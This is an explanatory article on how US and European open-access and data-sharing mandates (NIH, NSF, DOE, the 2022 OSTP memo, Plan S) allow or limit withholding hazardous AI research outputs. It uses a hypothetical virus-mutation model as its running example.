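# Open-access and data-sharing mandates and the withholding of hazardous AI results

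## What do openness mandates ask for, and what counts as withholding?

An openness mandate is a rule that requires people paid by a government or research funder to share their publications, their data and sometimes other outputs. Many large public funders in the United States and Europe now have one. US funders usually require a paper to be free to read on the day a journal publishes it, with the data behind it available at the same time.

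Some artificial intelligence (AI) models and methods could help someone do harm, so their authors may prefer to delay release, leave parts out, or choose who gets access. Whether a funder's openness rules allow this depends on what those rules cover, which varies much more than the phrase "open science" suggests.

### How the mandates grew

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, introduced a data-sharing policy before it required public access to papers. NIH (2003) expected anyone applying for $500,000 or more in direct costs in a single year to include a plan for sharing data or state why sharing was impossible. Some researchers objected to releasing data before they had published, so NIH compromised by setting the deadline at the time a journal accepts the main findings. In 2008, under an act of Congress, NIH began requiring researchers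 to send accepted manuscripts to PubMed Central, its free online archive, to be made public within 12 months of publication. *The National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* (2024) reports that this requirement had by then made more than 1.5 million articles publicly available.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) extended the idea beyond medicine. In *Increasing Access to the Results of Federally Funded Scientific Research*, its director, John Holdren (2013), told every federal agency that spent over $100 million a year on research and development to draw up a plan for access to papers and data, with a 12-month wait as the guideline for papers. In 2018, European and North American funders formed cOAlition S to carry out a stricter programme called Plan S. Its *Guidance on the Implementation of Plan S* requires papers from grant calls published since January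 1, 2021 to be free to everyone immediately. In the United States, Alondra Nelson (2022), in *Ensuring Free, Immediate, and Equitable Access to Federally Funded Research*, recommended that federal agencies of every size drop the 12-month wait by the end of 2025. NIH did so early, for manuscripts accepted from July 1, 2025, according to UC Santa Cruz Library's *NIH Revised Public Access Policy Moved Up to July 1, 2025*.

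US agencies have still adopted open-access mandates unevenly, and political support for the mandates has weakened. SPARC's *2022 Updated OSTP Policy Guidance*, a tracker run by an open-access advocacy group, listed 20 agencies with updated policies in effect in May 2026 and nine that had published none, including the Department of Defense. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported in 2026 that congressional documents describe OSTP as "in the process of repealing" the 2022 memo, and that a House committee had asked the National Science Foundation (NSF) to pause its new policies in the meantime. Chemistry World's *What next for open access as Coalition S scales back its ambitions?* describes the cOAlition S funders' new five-year strategy as more flexible than their original plan.

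Funders have justified these mandates in much the same terms for two decades. They argue that taxpayers have paid for the research and should be able to read it; Nelson wanted "no delay between taxpayers and the returns on their investments in research". They also argue that other scientists need the data to test whether findings hold up, and that openness speeds up research. As evidence that it does, Nelson cited the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments, companies and scientists voluntarily opened their papers and data immediately. Holdren had earlier added a commercial argument, citing the weather-forecasting industry that developed from open weather data.

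The reasons for openness do not weigh equally against restricting a hazardous result. Checking a finding requires only that a few competent people have access to the data. The argument that taxpayers should have access to the research they fund, taken literally, requires access for everyone. The argument that openness speeds up research falls between these two, because nobody can list in advance everyone who would make good use of a dataset.

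### How a mandate reaches a researcher

A White House memo does not bind researchers, and Nelson addressed hers to the heads of agencies and framed it as a recommendation. Caroline Winter surveyed the first reactions and found commentators worried about that framing and about whether anyone would face consequences for ignoring the memo. Each agency writes its own policy and, as OSTP explains, decides how to implement it and check compliance.

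The policy becomes binding when the agency writes it into the grant. At NIH, a general rulebook called the Grants Policy Statement is a term and condition of every grant award. Under the NIH (2020) data policy, each project also has its own data management and sharing plan, in which the applicant states which data the project will share, where, when and with what limits. Once NIH approves the plan, it too becomes a term of the award.

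With very few exceptions, NIH makes awards to universities and institutes, which are then responsible for their researchers' compliance. If a paper does not reach PubMed Central, NIH can delay the next instalment of a continuing grant and count the lapse against the institution in later funding decisions. If researchers do not follow their data plan, NIH can add special conditions to the award or terminate it. The cOAlition S funders may also withhold grant money, ignore non-compliant papers when they judge an applicant's record, or exclude the researcher from future calls. A researcher who wants to withhold something will therefore normally have to deal with a grants office and a programme officer well before any lawyer is involved.

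When an institution accepts NIH money, it gives NIH an irrevocable right to publish the accepted manuscript. An author who has second thoughts after a journal accepts the paper therefore cannot use copyright to stop NIH from posting it.

### What an AI project produces

A university team on a public grant might train a model on virus genomes to predict which mutations would let a virus evade the antibodies that vaccines produce. Research like this, done wholly by computer, is called in silico research. Vaccine makers would want the predictions, but so might someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. That makes the project dual-use research, which is done for good ends but has results that could also be used to do harm. An information hazard is the risk that true information causes harm by spreading. A ranked list of the most dangerous mutations would be an information hazard even if nobody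 outside the team ever ran the model.

The project leaves behind four kinds of output:

- The paper explains the method and reports how well it worked. The team may also post it as a preprint, a complete paper made public before peer review.
- The data include the genomes and laboratory measurements that went into training, and perhaps the predictions that came out.
- The code is the set of programs that prepare the data and train and run the model.
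- The model weights are the numbers the model learned in training. Whoever has them can run the model and modify it without repeating the training.

The paper, data, code and weights can each contain the hazard, but in very different amounts. A paper may convey little more than that the approach works, while the weights are a finished tool. Mandates also treat the four differently. Rules on papers cover only papers, and what rules on data cover depends on how they define data. NIH defines scientific data as recorded factual material good enough "to validate and replicate research findings", and excludes laboratory notebooks, preliminary analyses and drafts of papers. The definition mentions neither code nor weights.

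### Public, open and FAIR

In American policy documents, "public access" means that people can get federally funded papers and data free of charge, whatever the licence. Open access also removes most copyright and licensing restrictions, according to Temple University's *Federal Public Access Policies for Research*. Plan S is an open access policy in this sense, because its funders require by default a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the work as long as they credit the author. NIH considered calls for a licence of that sort but decided it could meet its goals without one. The difference matters little for a hazardous method, since someone who wants to misuse it needs to read the paper but doesn't need permission to reprint it.

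An embargo is a period after publication during which a paper may stay behind a paywall or a dataset may stay closed. The 12-month embargo protected publishers' subscription income. Anyone with a university library login could still read dangerous findings during that time, so abolishing the embargo removed no safety measure.

Data policies also draw on the FAIR principles, which hold that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. In practice, that means a permanent identifier, a catalogue entry, standard formats and clear terms of use. NIH encourages researchers to follow the principles. A dataset can meet them without being open, as long as outsiders can find out that it exists and how to apply for access.

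### Ways of holding back

Withholding, as a general term, covers any choice to share less than everything with everyone at once. The team with the virus model has several options, here in rough order from mildest to strongest:

- It can delay, finishing the paper and then sitting on it for six months while vaccine makers act on the predictions.
- It can redact, publishing the finding but leaving out the ranked mutations or a decisive training step.
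- It can set up controlled access, giving the full list or the weights only to approved users who accept conditions. For sensitive data in general, Nelson's memo mentions secure data centres and data use agreements.
- It can disclose privately, telling only the people able to fix the problem. Computer security researchers routinely do this with software flaws: they inform the vendor and hold off publishing until a patch is ready.
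- It can stay silent, so that nobody outside the team learns of the result at all.

The order is only rough, since a five-year delay may harm science more than a quick and fair access committee would. The options can also be combined, and one can become another. A delay that nobody lifts becomes silence, and private disclosure usually ends in publication, which makes it a delay.

### Three duties that are easy to confuse

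Mandates can impose three different obligations: to share a published paper in a certain way, to publish at all, and to share data whether or not a paper appears. People often call all three "open access", but what someone with a hazardous result can withhold under a mandate depends largely on which of them it imposes.

Most well-known mandates are rules about sharing published papers. The NIH policy applies to manuscripts that a journal has accepted, and the public gets access on the day of publication. Plan S likewise requires open access "immediately upon publication", and its funders only encourage preprints and open data. These policies leave the time before publication to the authors, so a team that waits a year to submit, or never submits, doesn't break them. Authors can also remove a detail before acceptance without breaking the NIH policy, which covers the accepted manuscript with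 all its tables and supplementary material. Any detail still in the manuscript at acceptance becomes public with the rest.

A duty to publish is much rarer and, where it exists, less strict. The NSF comes closest. It expects researchers to submit significant findings promptly for publication, according to the policy quoted in the National Communication Association's *2026 starts mandatory free immediate and public access*, but "significant" and "promptly" leave plenty of room for judgement. NIH may soon go further. On December 3, 2026, Newsroom America carried an NIH announcement in which director Jay Bhattacharya said the agency would shortly issue a draft policy proposing that all NIH-supported researchers share their results as preprints. Preprints do not need a journal's acceptance, so such a rule could apply while researchers are still deciding whether to submit to one. How much it would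 change depends on the draft, which NIH has not yet released.

The duty most likely to surprise a cautious team is the duty to share data without a paper. NIH defines scientific data "regardless of whether the data are used to support scholarly publications", partly so that the policy would cover unpublished null and negative findings. Researchers must share the data they have agreed to share by the time of an associated publication or the end of the award period, whichever comes first. The 2022 memo is looser on this point, since Nelson left each agency to work out approaches and timelines for data with no associated paper. NIH requires researchers to share only the data promised in their approved plan, which they write when they apply for funding, before anyone knows what the model will do. They can revise the plan later, but only with NIH's approval.

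Suppose the virus team has an NIH grant that ends in June 2028, with an ordinary data-sharing plan that promises its training data to a public repository. After seeing what the model can do, the team decides not to publish a paper, which breaks no rule about papers. But it must still deposit the genomes and measurements by the end of June, and another competent group might be able to use them to rebuild the model.

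## What does the 2022 White House memo let researchers hold back?

Many of the rules that now govern US research grants began with a memo that Alondra Nelson sent to federal agencies on August 25, 2022. Nelson listed many reasons for keeping data closed but hardly any for keeping a published paper closed, so a researcher with a hazardous result has much more room to withhold a dataset than a paper. The NSF has increased that difference in its own rules.

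### How the memo treats papers and data

In Section 3(a), which covers papers, Nelson asked agencies to make peer-reviewed publications free to everyone "without any embargo or delay after publication". Two phrases soften this a little. Agencies should act "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", and free access applies "by default", which implies that there can be exceptions, though Nelson gave no examples. Agencies' plans should also describe which "restrictions, including attribution, may apply" to papers, but that passage is about reuse rights, meaning what people may do with a paper once they have it.

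Sections 3(b) and 3(c), which cover data, make explicit exceptions. The data underlying a paper should be freely available by default when the paper comes out, unless a limit in section 3(c)(i) applies. That section lists legal, privacy, ethical, technical, intellectual property and security limits, and footnote 10 adds that security includes national security. It also allows for "any other potential restrictions or limitations", such as the terms of the grant, a data use agreement, or conditions set by an institutional review board, the committee that approves research on human subjects.

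The memo does not use the words "misuse" or "dual use", so an AI team would have to justify withholding results on other grounds. The virus team from the previous section could easily cite national security, since a ranked list of mutations that defeat vaccines is a national security matter on almost any reading. That argument is harder to make for a model that writes convincing scam messages, because it threatens individuals more than the nation. Its developers would probably have to rely on "ethical" limits or on the catch-all.

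Nelson did not explain why the memo allows so few exceptions for papers, but a sensible reason is that a paywall does little to contain a paper once it is published. Data may never have left the laboratory, so limits on sharing it can still work. This reasoning is weaker for a paper on an AI method, because the text itself may contain the training recipe. Researchers might want to publish a short version for everyone and give the full version only to approved readers, but the memo has no provision for that.

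Where the authors put a dangerous detail therefore affects whether they can withhold it. If the virus team prints its ranked mutations as a table in the manuscript, the list becomes freely available with the paper, but the limits in section 3(c)(i) can apply if the team keeps the list as a separate dataset. The authors need to choose before they submit.

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and the memo may not cover conference papers. Under footnote 4, "scholarly publications" always include peer-reviewed journal articles and "may" include conference papers. Each agency can decide whether to include conference papers.

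### What counts as appropriate sharing

Section 3(c)(ii) covers what should happen to data that a researcher cannot simply post online. Agencies should plan to "maximize appropriate sharing" of it, for example by offering limited access in ways that reduce the risk. (Nelson described this as the data "identified in Section 3(a)", which deals only with papers. She almost certainly meant 3(b).)

Footnote 11 explains "appropriate". Agencies should maximise public access while protecting confidentiality, privacy, business secrets and security, and avoiding harm to intellectual property rights, innovation and US competitiveness. They should also weigh the value of long-term access against its cost and paperwork. Nelson gave no weights for these considerations, so the memo doesn't specify how large a security risk must be to justify closing a dataset. Commercial and economic reasons for closing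 data also have the same standing as safety reasons.

The footnote might support a security exception for papers too. It refers to "research results and data", which is broader than data alone, and section 3(a) also contains the phrase "as appropriate", where "appropriate" arguably has the same meaning. But Nelson attached the footnote to the clause on data, so an agency that wanted to apply the rule on papers strictly could easily reject this argument.

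Footnote 12 gives four examples of limited access: secure research data centres, data use agreements, "perturbing identifiable information" and "excluding sensitive variables". These examples seem to be meant for personal data. Perturbing means altering records slightly so that nobody can recognise the people in them while the overall statistics stay about right. This does little for a hazardous dataset, because enough noise to make a ranking of mutations useless to an attacker would also make it useless to a vaccine maker. Leaving out a variable works better, provided that the hazardous information is all in one column. Data centres and use agreements are the easiest to apply to hazardous data, since they control who gets the data and under what conditions.

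### The general clause on national security

A sentence in section 6 narrows the gap between how the memo treats papers and data. Nelson asked agencies to carry out all the memo's provisions, including the one on papers, only as far as is feasible and consistent with law, privacy, indigenous rights, foreign policy and "national security considerations". An agency could therefore write a national security exception for papers and still follow the memo.

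The agency decides whether to allow a security exception, though. Section 6 also says that the memo creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so researchers cannot use it to obtain an exception their agency has refused, nor can members of the public use it to force the release of a dataset that an agency has agreed to keep closed. What a researcher may hold back depends on each agency's own rules.

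### The National Science Foundation

The NSF introduced its new rules in two steps. Its *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) requires researchers with awards made from December 8, 2025, to share all data supporting a publication at the time of publication. A 2026 notice of the same title added the rule on papers for awards made from January 22, 2026. The NSF had planned to publish a new edition of its grants rulebook, but postponed it after an executive order on grantmaking and has since issued changes separately.

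Researchers must deposit the accepted manuscript in the NSF's public repository "at or before the time of publication". The rule covers juried conference papers and workshop proceedings as well as journal articles, so most academic AI papers fall under it. The NSF notice contains no exception for hazardous papers and no procedure for requesting one, so an NSF-funded team that wants to withhold something from the public has to leave it out of the accepted manuscript.

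For data, the NSF allows exceptions. In its December notice, it said researchers "should" describe and justify an exception in their data management and sharing plan. Six weeks later, it changed "should" to "must". Its examples of acceptable reasons are protecting the privacy and rights of research subjects, the validity of results, the integrity of collections, and "the legitimate interest of investigators". Security is not among them, though the list is only illustrative.

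The form that applicants fill in goes further. Since April 27, 2026 they have had to write their plans in an online form, which divides a project's outputs into broad categories and has a section on access limits for each. The introduction to that section lists legal, privacy, ethical, technical, confidentiality, security and intellectual property concerns, which is nearly the list in section 3(c)(i) of the memo. NSF (2026) then offers seven ready-made grounds for not sharing, plus the option to write in another, and an applicant can select up to six for each category. Two of the seven bear directly on hazardous AI results:

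- "Dual Use Concerns" applies where someone might misuse the data in ways that damage people's human rights or the interests of the country.
- "National Competitiveness" covers data that could harm US security or economic interests, including technologies that would make the country less competitive if researchers shared them.

The other five concern data sovereignty (for instance, data belonging to Native American tribes), the protection of human subjects, legal obligations, natural resources such as endangered species, and a lack of money or staff.

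The dual-use ground is broader than anything in the memo. Because it mentions individual human rights, it could cover a face-recognition dataset that might help a government track dissidents, even if no American interest were at stake. The competitiveness ground is also broad, but in a way that has little to do with safety, since a team could use it to withhold a harmless but valuable training method.

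The applicant must explain and justify each ground they tick, and reviewers use the answers to help judge whether an exception is reasonable, according to the instructions in NSF's *Data Management and Sharing Plan*. The plan counts as part of the proposal, so a weak justification could hurt the application. A strong one perhaps could too, if the reviewers care a lot about open data. An applicant who answers "Not Applicable" to the question of when the data will be shared must also have a justified exception, according to MBLWHOI Library's *Preparing an NSF Data Management & Sharing Plan (DMSP)* (2026), a guide for researchers at two marine science institutes in Woods Hole, Massachusetts.

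The guide includes a sample justification for restricting data on dual-use grounds. The imagined applicant cannot share detailed maps and acoustic measurements of the sea floor because they would expose "sensitive undersea navigation". The applicant offers instead to keep the raw data in a secure repository and give qualified researchers access under a restricted-use agreement. The explanation takes only two sentences, so a request for controlled access may need very little text, though a librarian wrote this one as a model answer and NSF reviewers might not accept it. The virus team could write something very similar about its ranked mutations while still sharing the genomes openly.

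Timing is the harder problem, because applicants must set out their exceptions when they first submit the proposal. The virus team might not discover that its model is dangerous until the second year of the grant. It would then need prior written approval from the NSF programme officer to add an exception if that changes the project's "objectives or scope". It is unclear from the NSF notice whether withholding a dataset that the team had promised to share is such a change, so a cautious team would ask the officer.

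### The Department of Energy

The Department of Energy (DOE) funds a great deal of physics and computing research and includes the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. DOE's *Data Management and Sharing Plan (DMSP) Requirements*, a letter of instructions to the department's grants officers dated December 2, 2025, applies the sharing duty only to "unclassified and otherwise unrestricted" digital data. This excludes classified data and controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but must be protected under law or government policy. Researchers with either kind of data therefore do not need to argue for an exception.

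For everything else, a DOE plan must address any limits on sharing. The main text of DOE's rules lists the reasons for such limits almost word for word from footnote 11 of the 2022 memo, from confidentiality and security to US competitiveness. The letter also has applicants consider "risk-mitigated limited access" as an alternative to withholding the data completely. For this, DOE's guidance for researchers recommends reduced datasets, aggregated data, or tiered access, in which different users see different amounts.

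DOE adds a condition that is not in the NSF's notices. If researchers will not share their data publicly, their plan should describe how others could still validate and replicate the results. DOE accepts several methods, including repeating the original analysis or comparing the results with a new experiment. The virus team could let an independent laboratory test a sample of its predictions under a confidentiality agreement, which would let others check the findings without the team publishing the list.

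DOE is stricter than the memo about the data in figures. Plans should make all the data "displayed" in a paper open and machine-readable at publication, including the numbers behind its charts and images. A team that plots its most dangerous predictions, thinking that readers could not recover exact values from a graph, would have to declare a limit on sharing those numbers too.

DOE gives researchers more room to withhold papers than the NSF does. The *Publications Public Access Guidance* from DOE's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI) applies the requirement to all papers from DOE-funded work "unless otherwise prohibited by law, regulation, or policy". The word "policy" matters because an agency can change a policy without Congress. But the exception requires an actual prohibition, so an author's own judgement that a paper is too dangerous would not qualify.

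A DOE grant recipient that has not supplied a plan by the time of the award has 90 days to do so. If it misses the deadline, or if the plan falls short of the requirements, DOE can withhold payments, suspend the award or end it. DOE must approve any changes to a plan.

### The Defense Department's withdrawn rule

The Department of Defense (DoD) nearly added similar duties to its research contracts. The *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2024), a change to DoD's contracting rules proposed on September 26, 2024, would have required contractors to send their accepted manuscripts to a public repository. Contractors would also have had to submit a data management plan, usually of no more than two pages, within 30 days of winning the contract. DoD's programme manager would have approved or rejected the plan.

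The proposal dealt with hazardous work in two ways. It applied only to contracts that included fundamental research, meaning research whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly rather than restricted for commercial or national security reasons. Much of the sorting of open from restricted work would therefore have happened before anyone wrote a data plan. The plan would also have stated that the contractor could not release the data wherever there were "national security or controlled unclassified information concerns".

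On July 18, 2025, DoD withdrew the proposal, explaining in its notice of withdrawal, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), that existing policy and regulation already did enough to improve public access. It gave no security reason, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that the department thought openness too risky. The proposal implemented a recommendation that auditors made in 2019 about the 2013 memo, and was not a response to the 2022 memo. Still, because of the withdrawal, defence contractors have no new contract clauses on public access, and DoD's clearest published statement on closing research data for security reasons never took effect.

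### Other agencies and what auditors checked

Agencies also differ in which grants their new rules cover. According to SPARC's status list, updated in May 2026, the Department of Agriculture applied its rules on papers and data to both new and existing awards from April 7, 2026, while the NSF's rules cover only new awards. The terms of a 2024 NSF grant still allow a team to wait 12 months before making a paper free to read, although the NSF has removed that embargo for PDF files in its repository.

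It is harder to find out which agencies accept security as a reason for withholding. *Core Elements of Federal Public Access Policies*, by SPARC and HELIOS Open, which promotes open scholarship in universities, compares the data rules of 17 agencies. It has a row for whether plans must identify "data that can't be shared" but none for the reasons, so it doesn't mention security. The companion table on papers covers 18 agencies and has no row for exceptions. Advocates of openness compiled both tables, and the policies themselves may still allow withholding on security grounds, as DOE's and the NSF's do.

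SPARC had no updated policy to compare for several agencies with an interest in security, including the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. NIST's published award conditions follow the older approach and give researchers up to 12 months to make a paper free to read. SPARC also reported that a few agencies had paused work on their policies while waiting for further guidance from the administration.

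In *Federal Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed nine research funders. By April 2026, seven had issued updated plans or policies, while the Department of Transportation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were still drafting theirs. GAO judged that five of the seven fully followed the 2022 memo. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Agriculture fell short because their plans did not explain what readers may do with a paper beyond reading it. NSF officials told GAO they would address this in the next edition of their grants guide. An Agriculture official wanted to hear more from those affected first.

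GAO's count looks better than SPARC's partly because GAO includes agencies that have only a plan. GAO's seven agencies include Defense and the Social Security Administration, which SPARC lists as having no updated policy. This matters to researchers because a plan may only describe what an agency intends to require.

GAO based its overall verdict on four points, all concerning papers: how people get access, how widely access reaches, reuse rights, and whether grants can pay publishing costs. It did not assess the rules on data, which contain nearly all the memo's limits, so an agency's result doesn't show whether it has a workable procedure for dangerous datasets. Most of GAO's remaining criticism was about money. It warned that the nine agencies' spending on publishing charges might triple, and found that only NIH had begun to plan for this.

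### Where the memo stands now

The 2022 memo is still in use, but its future is doubtful. DOE cited it as a basis for the December 2025 instructions, and GAO measured agencies against it in May 2026. GAO wrote of what the memo "required", although Nelson had phrased it as a recommendation. However, AIP has reported that OSTP is working on a repeal, as covered in the previous section.

The current administration has added a second basis for openness. On May 23, 2025, the White House issued an executive order, Restoring Gold Standard Science, that set out nine principles for federally funded research, including transparency. In June, OSTP issued guidance that, according to SPARC, gave agencies 60 days to write plans for carrying out the order. The guidance names open-access journals and public data repositories as ways to make research transparent. The NSF based its new data-sharing requirement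 on its own Gold Standard plan, which carries out that guidance, and did not mention the 2022 memo. Many other agencies' Gold Standard plans also present their public access rules as part of the new policy.

A repeal would therefore change less than it might seem to. The NSF's rules would keep their stated basis, and DOE's letter remains in force until the department cancels or replaces it. Both agencies have also copied the memo's limits into their own documents, so the grounds for withholding would survive. A repeal would most affect the agencies that have yet to publish a policy. Section 6 of the 2022 memo kept the parts of the 2013 memo that it did not replace, so those agencies could presumably keep following the older guidance, including its 12-month wait for papers, unless OSTP withdrew that too.

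## What must NIH-funded researchers share, and what may they keep back?

NIH issued its data policy in October 2020, almost two years before the White House memo, and gave researchers fewer reasons for keeping data closed. The memo and the NSF's form both mention security, but NIH mentions only "legal, ethical, or technical" factors, so a team with a hazardous dataset has to justify withholding it under one of those headings. Researchers can withhold details of a paper only until a journal accepts the manuscript, and NIH now plans to require them to post a public version before acceptance.

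### From application to deadline

The NIH Data Management and Sharing Policy took effect on January 25, 2023. It replaced the 2003 policy, which had a $500,000 threshold, and applies to every NIH-funded project that generates scientific data, whatever the size of the grant. Training and infrastructure grants are exempt.

Applicants submit a data-sharing plan with their application. NIH's draft policy would have required plans only at the "Just-in-Time" stage, when the agency collects final paperwork from the applicants it is likely to fund. Commenters objected that institutions would have too little time to check plans they would have to honour, and that applicants could not budget for data sharing before they had planned it. In response, NIH moved submission to the application stage, but its staff still review plans only at the Just-in-Time stage, according to Becker Medical Library's *Updated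 Resources for 2026 NIH Data Management and Sharing Plan Format*, a guide from Washington University in St. Louis. In June 2026, an NIH official said the agency was seriously considering moving submission to that stage too.

Programme staff at the NIH institute or centre that would fund the project assess the plan. Peer reviewers may comment on the budget for data sharing, but their comments do not affect the application's score. Asking to restrict data therefore doesn't risk losing points with reviewers, as it might at NSF. The drawback is that programme staff make the decision, and the policy sets out no procedure for consulting someone who understands how others could misuse the data.

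After NIH approves the plan and makes the award, data behind a journal article are due by publication and other data by the end of the funded period, as described earlier. A no-cost extension, which gives a team more time but no more money, postpones the second deadline. Many projects will have to meet both deadlines, for different datasets.

The second deadline applies even if a team never publishes a paper. NIH added it after commenters asked for a fixed limit in such cases, reasoning that data from unpublished research still matter for accountability. NIH was thinking mainly of disappointing results, but the rule applies equally to dangerous ones. A one-year no-cost extension would move the virus team's deadline from June 2028 to June 2029 and give vaccine makers another year to act on the predictions, but the team would still have to share the data.

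Researchers may keep data to themselves until a deadline arrives. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, describes the policy as flexible enough to allow temporary restrictions such as embargoes and periods of exclusive use. NIH asks researchers to share data "as soon as possible", but it can't easily enforce this, so in practice a team can usually delay for the length of its grant.

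NIH's definition of scientific data also excludes preliminary analyses, so the virus team might argue that it need not share a ranking no laboratory has tested. That argument would fail once the team had confirmed the top predictions by experiment, which is also when the ranking would become most useful to an attacker.

### What NIH accepts as a reason

Many commenters on the draft asked NIH to make sharing the default and allow only well-justified exceptions. NIH declined to require researchers to share all scientific data, because appropriate sharing varies so much between fields. Instead, it told researchers to "maximize the appropriate sharing" of their data and to explain any legal, ethical or technical limits in their plans. It also revised the text to clarify that these limits do not apply only to data from human participants. Without that change, NIH staff could have read "ethical"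 as covering only consent and privacy, and the virus team would have had almost no limits to cite in its plan.

Researchers now use a new form to state their limits on data sharing. NIH (2026) replaced the old narrative plan of about two pages with seven short elements. NIH calls the form a pilot, but it is required for applications due on or after May 25, 2026. NIH had evaluated more than 1,100 plans since 2023 and found most acceptable, either immediately or after minor revisions, but often too long. The policy behind the form has not changed, according to NIH's *2026 Pilot Data Management and Sharing Plan Format Available* (2026).

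Most of the elements are yes-or-no questions. In the first, applicants state whether they will practice "maximum appropriate sharing" of the data underlying papers, preprints and other findings. Those who answer no, or who expect to limit sharing in some other way, have up to 300 words to describe the limits and give a specific reason. Applicants cannot withhold a dataset by leaving it off the form's table of expected data, because NIH states that an omission does not imply the data will stay closed.

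A template for the new form reproduces guidance in which NIH gives six examples of justifiable reasons for limiting sharing:

- The consent that participants will give rules out sharing or limits it.
- Consent that participants gave earlier, for instance for stored tissue samples, has the same effect.
- Sharing would threaten participants' privacy or safety, and measures such as removing identifying details would not protect them enough.
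- A federal, state, local or tribal law, regulation or policy explicitly prohibits disclosure.
- An existing or expected agreement restricts sharing, for example one with another funder, a research partner or a repository.
- Nobody could digitise the data with reasonable effort.

NIH also gives three examples of reasons that are generally not good enough: the dataset is too small, few people will want it, and no suitable repository exists. The lists are older than the form. Goldman's *Can I make my data available only upon request?*, a September 2025 answer on a Harvard Medical School library site, gives the same nine examples.

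Neither list mentions misuse, so NIH has not told applicants whether danger to the public is a good reason for restricting data. Because both lists contain only examples, programme staff can accept other reasons, but applicants cannot predict whether they will.

Some of the six examples might still help. The safety example protects only research participants, and the virus project has none. The prohibition example applies if another government rule already forbids disclosure; the team's own worry is not enough. The agreement example is the most flexible because it includes agreements that a team expects to make. If a vaccine company had supplied the laboratory measurements on condition that they stay private, the virus team could cite the contract. This is an odd basis for a safety decision, though, because it depends on who the team's partners are rather than how dangerous the data might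 be. A team without such a partner would have to make its own argument under "ethical".

The template's sample answer suggests how specific such an argument should be. The imaginary applicant is studying fewer than 20 people with Williams syndrome, a rare condition that affects facial features, all recruited around New York City. The applicant explains why removing names would not stop others from recognising these people, and concludes that the team will not share the data at all. The virus team could likewise explain who might misuse its ranked list and why a partly redacted list would be either useless or still dangerous. It would have to be careful, however, because NIH may make plans public, and an attacker could learn what to look for from a very persuasive account of why a dataset is dangerous.

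NIH's wording on security is of little help to the team. In its draft guidance, NIH had asked researchers to describe how they would keep data secure, for example through encryption and back-ups. It removed that prompt from the final version because, NIH said, institutions and repositories were better placed to deal with security. The prompt concerned theft and loss, so its removal shows little about NIH's attitude to data that are dangerous in anyone's hands. In 2023, University of Rochester Medical Center's *What data needs to be shared under the DMS Policy?* quoted NIH as expecting sharing "consistent with privacy, security, informed consent, and proprietary issues". The team could cite that phrase, but it is unclear whose security NIH meant, and NIH's 2026 notice about the form does not mention security.

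The policy supports controlled access more than outright refusal. When data carry explicit limits on later use, NIH requires researchers to tell the repository about them and considers access controls necessary to enforce them. It notes that non-human data may carry such limits too. But researchers generally shouldn't keep the data themselves and vet requests by email. UC Merced's *FAQ* says researchers can't share data on request, because NIH prefers repositories. The virus team would therefore need a repository willing to check who wants the data and why.

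### When the danger appears later

NIH decided not to let applicants answer "to be determined" in their plans. Researchers used to need NIH's permission to change an approved plan. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2026) ended that requirement, and since October 1, 2026, researchers have only had to report changes in their annual progress report.

A team that discovers a hazard in the second year of a grant can therefore change its plan, keep the data closed and explain the change in its next report, whereas an NSF team may have to ask first. NIH's examples of changes are new scientific directions, repositories and timelines. They don't include restricting data that the team had promised to share openly, though the list is not exhaustive.

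The change probably doesn't let researchers excuse themselves from sharing. NIH describes it as a change to paperwork, not policy, and under the 2020 policy NIH staff still review updated plans and judge whether researchers have described their limits on sharing appropriately. Staff could presumably read the progress report and object. By then the data would have stayed closed for some months, which is much safer than having to release them while a request was pending.

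Beginning with the 2027 fiscal year, NIH will also require researchers with active awards to submit a plan in the new format with a progress report, even if they applied before 2023 and have worked under the 2003 policy until now. Some of these teams will already have trained their models, so unlike ordinary applicants, they will be able to describe a known hazard.

### What NIH can do to a team that refuses

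While a grant is running, NIH can respond to a breach of the data-sharing plan by imposing special conditions or terminating the grant. After the grant ends, NIH may consider the breach in later funding decisions about the institution. For research contracts, NIH enforces the plan under federal procurement rules.

A team that has published nothing does not have to share its data until the last day of the funded period, so by the time it breaks its promise, NIH has no award left to terminate. NIH can then only threaten future funding, and that threat falls on the university, which may have hundreds of other NIH grants. The university therefore has good reason to press a cautious team to deposit its data, or at least to amend the plan properly before the deadline.

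NIH staff should notice if a team shares nothing. Since October 2024, progress reports have had to state whether the project has generated scientific data, whether the team has shared them, and where, with a permanent identifier for each dataset. But every sanction in the policy is something NIH "may" do, and the policy contains no information on how often researchers share their data or what happens to those who don't.

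### Data that NIH wants researchers to restrict

NIH (2025) has proposed compulsory restrictions on information about people. Its draft policy, published on December 18, 2025, lists 11 types of human data that institutions would have to protect at every stage of a project. Four describe how a person's cells work: genomic data, epigenomic data (chemical changes that affect how genes work), transcriptomic data (which genes are active) and proteomic data (which proteins are present). The others are health records, financial records, individual clinical trial data, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, precise locations, personal identifiers, and images of the face or head.

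Researchers could share these data openly only if participants have explicitly consented to open sharing and the institution has determined that the risk is very low, or if federal law or an international agreement requires or authorises it. In all other cases the data would have to go through controlled access, and a website open to anyone who registers would not qualify. Under NIH's four minimum standards for controlled access, the repository must review each request before granting it, confirm the requester's identity, restrict sharing with certain foreign countries, and protect the data to a recognised security standard.

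NIH gave privacy and national security as reasons. It wrote the draft partly in response to a Justice Department rule meant to keep bulk data about Americans away from "countries of concern", and partly in response to a 2023 law that required NIH to account for national security when sharing genomic data. NIH already bars institutions in those countries from its controlled-access repositories and limits the sharing of generative AI models trained on controlled data.

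This makes it seem less likely that NIH left misuse out of its general data policy because it objects to restriction on principle. NIH wants data shared as widely as possible, but it is prepared to close whole categories when it sees a threat. The threat here, though, is that an adversary could learn about the people in a dataset. The draft doesn't apply to non-human data, so it would not cover the virus genomes. It would also remove non-human genomes from NIH's separate 2014 genomic data policy, which would leave virus sequences under the general policy and its three factors.

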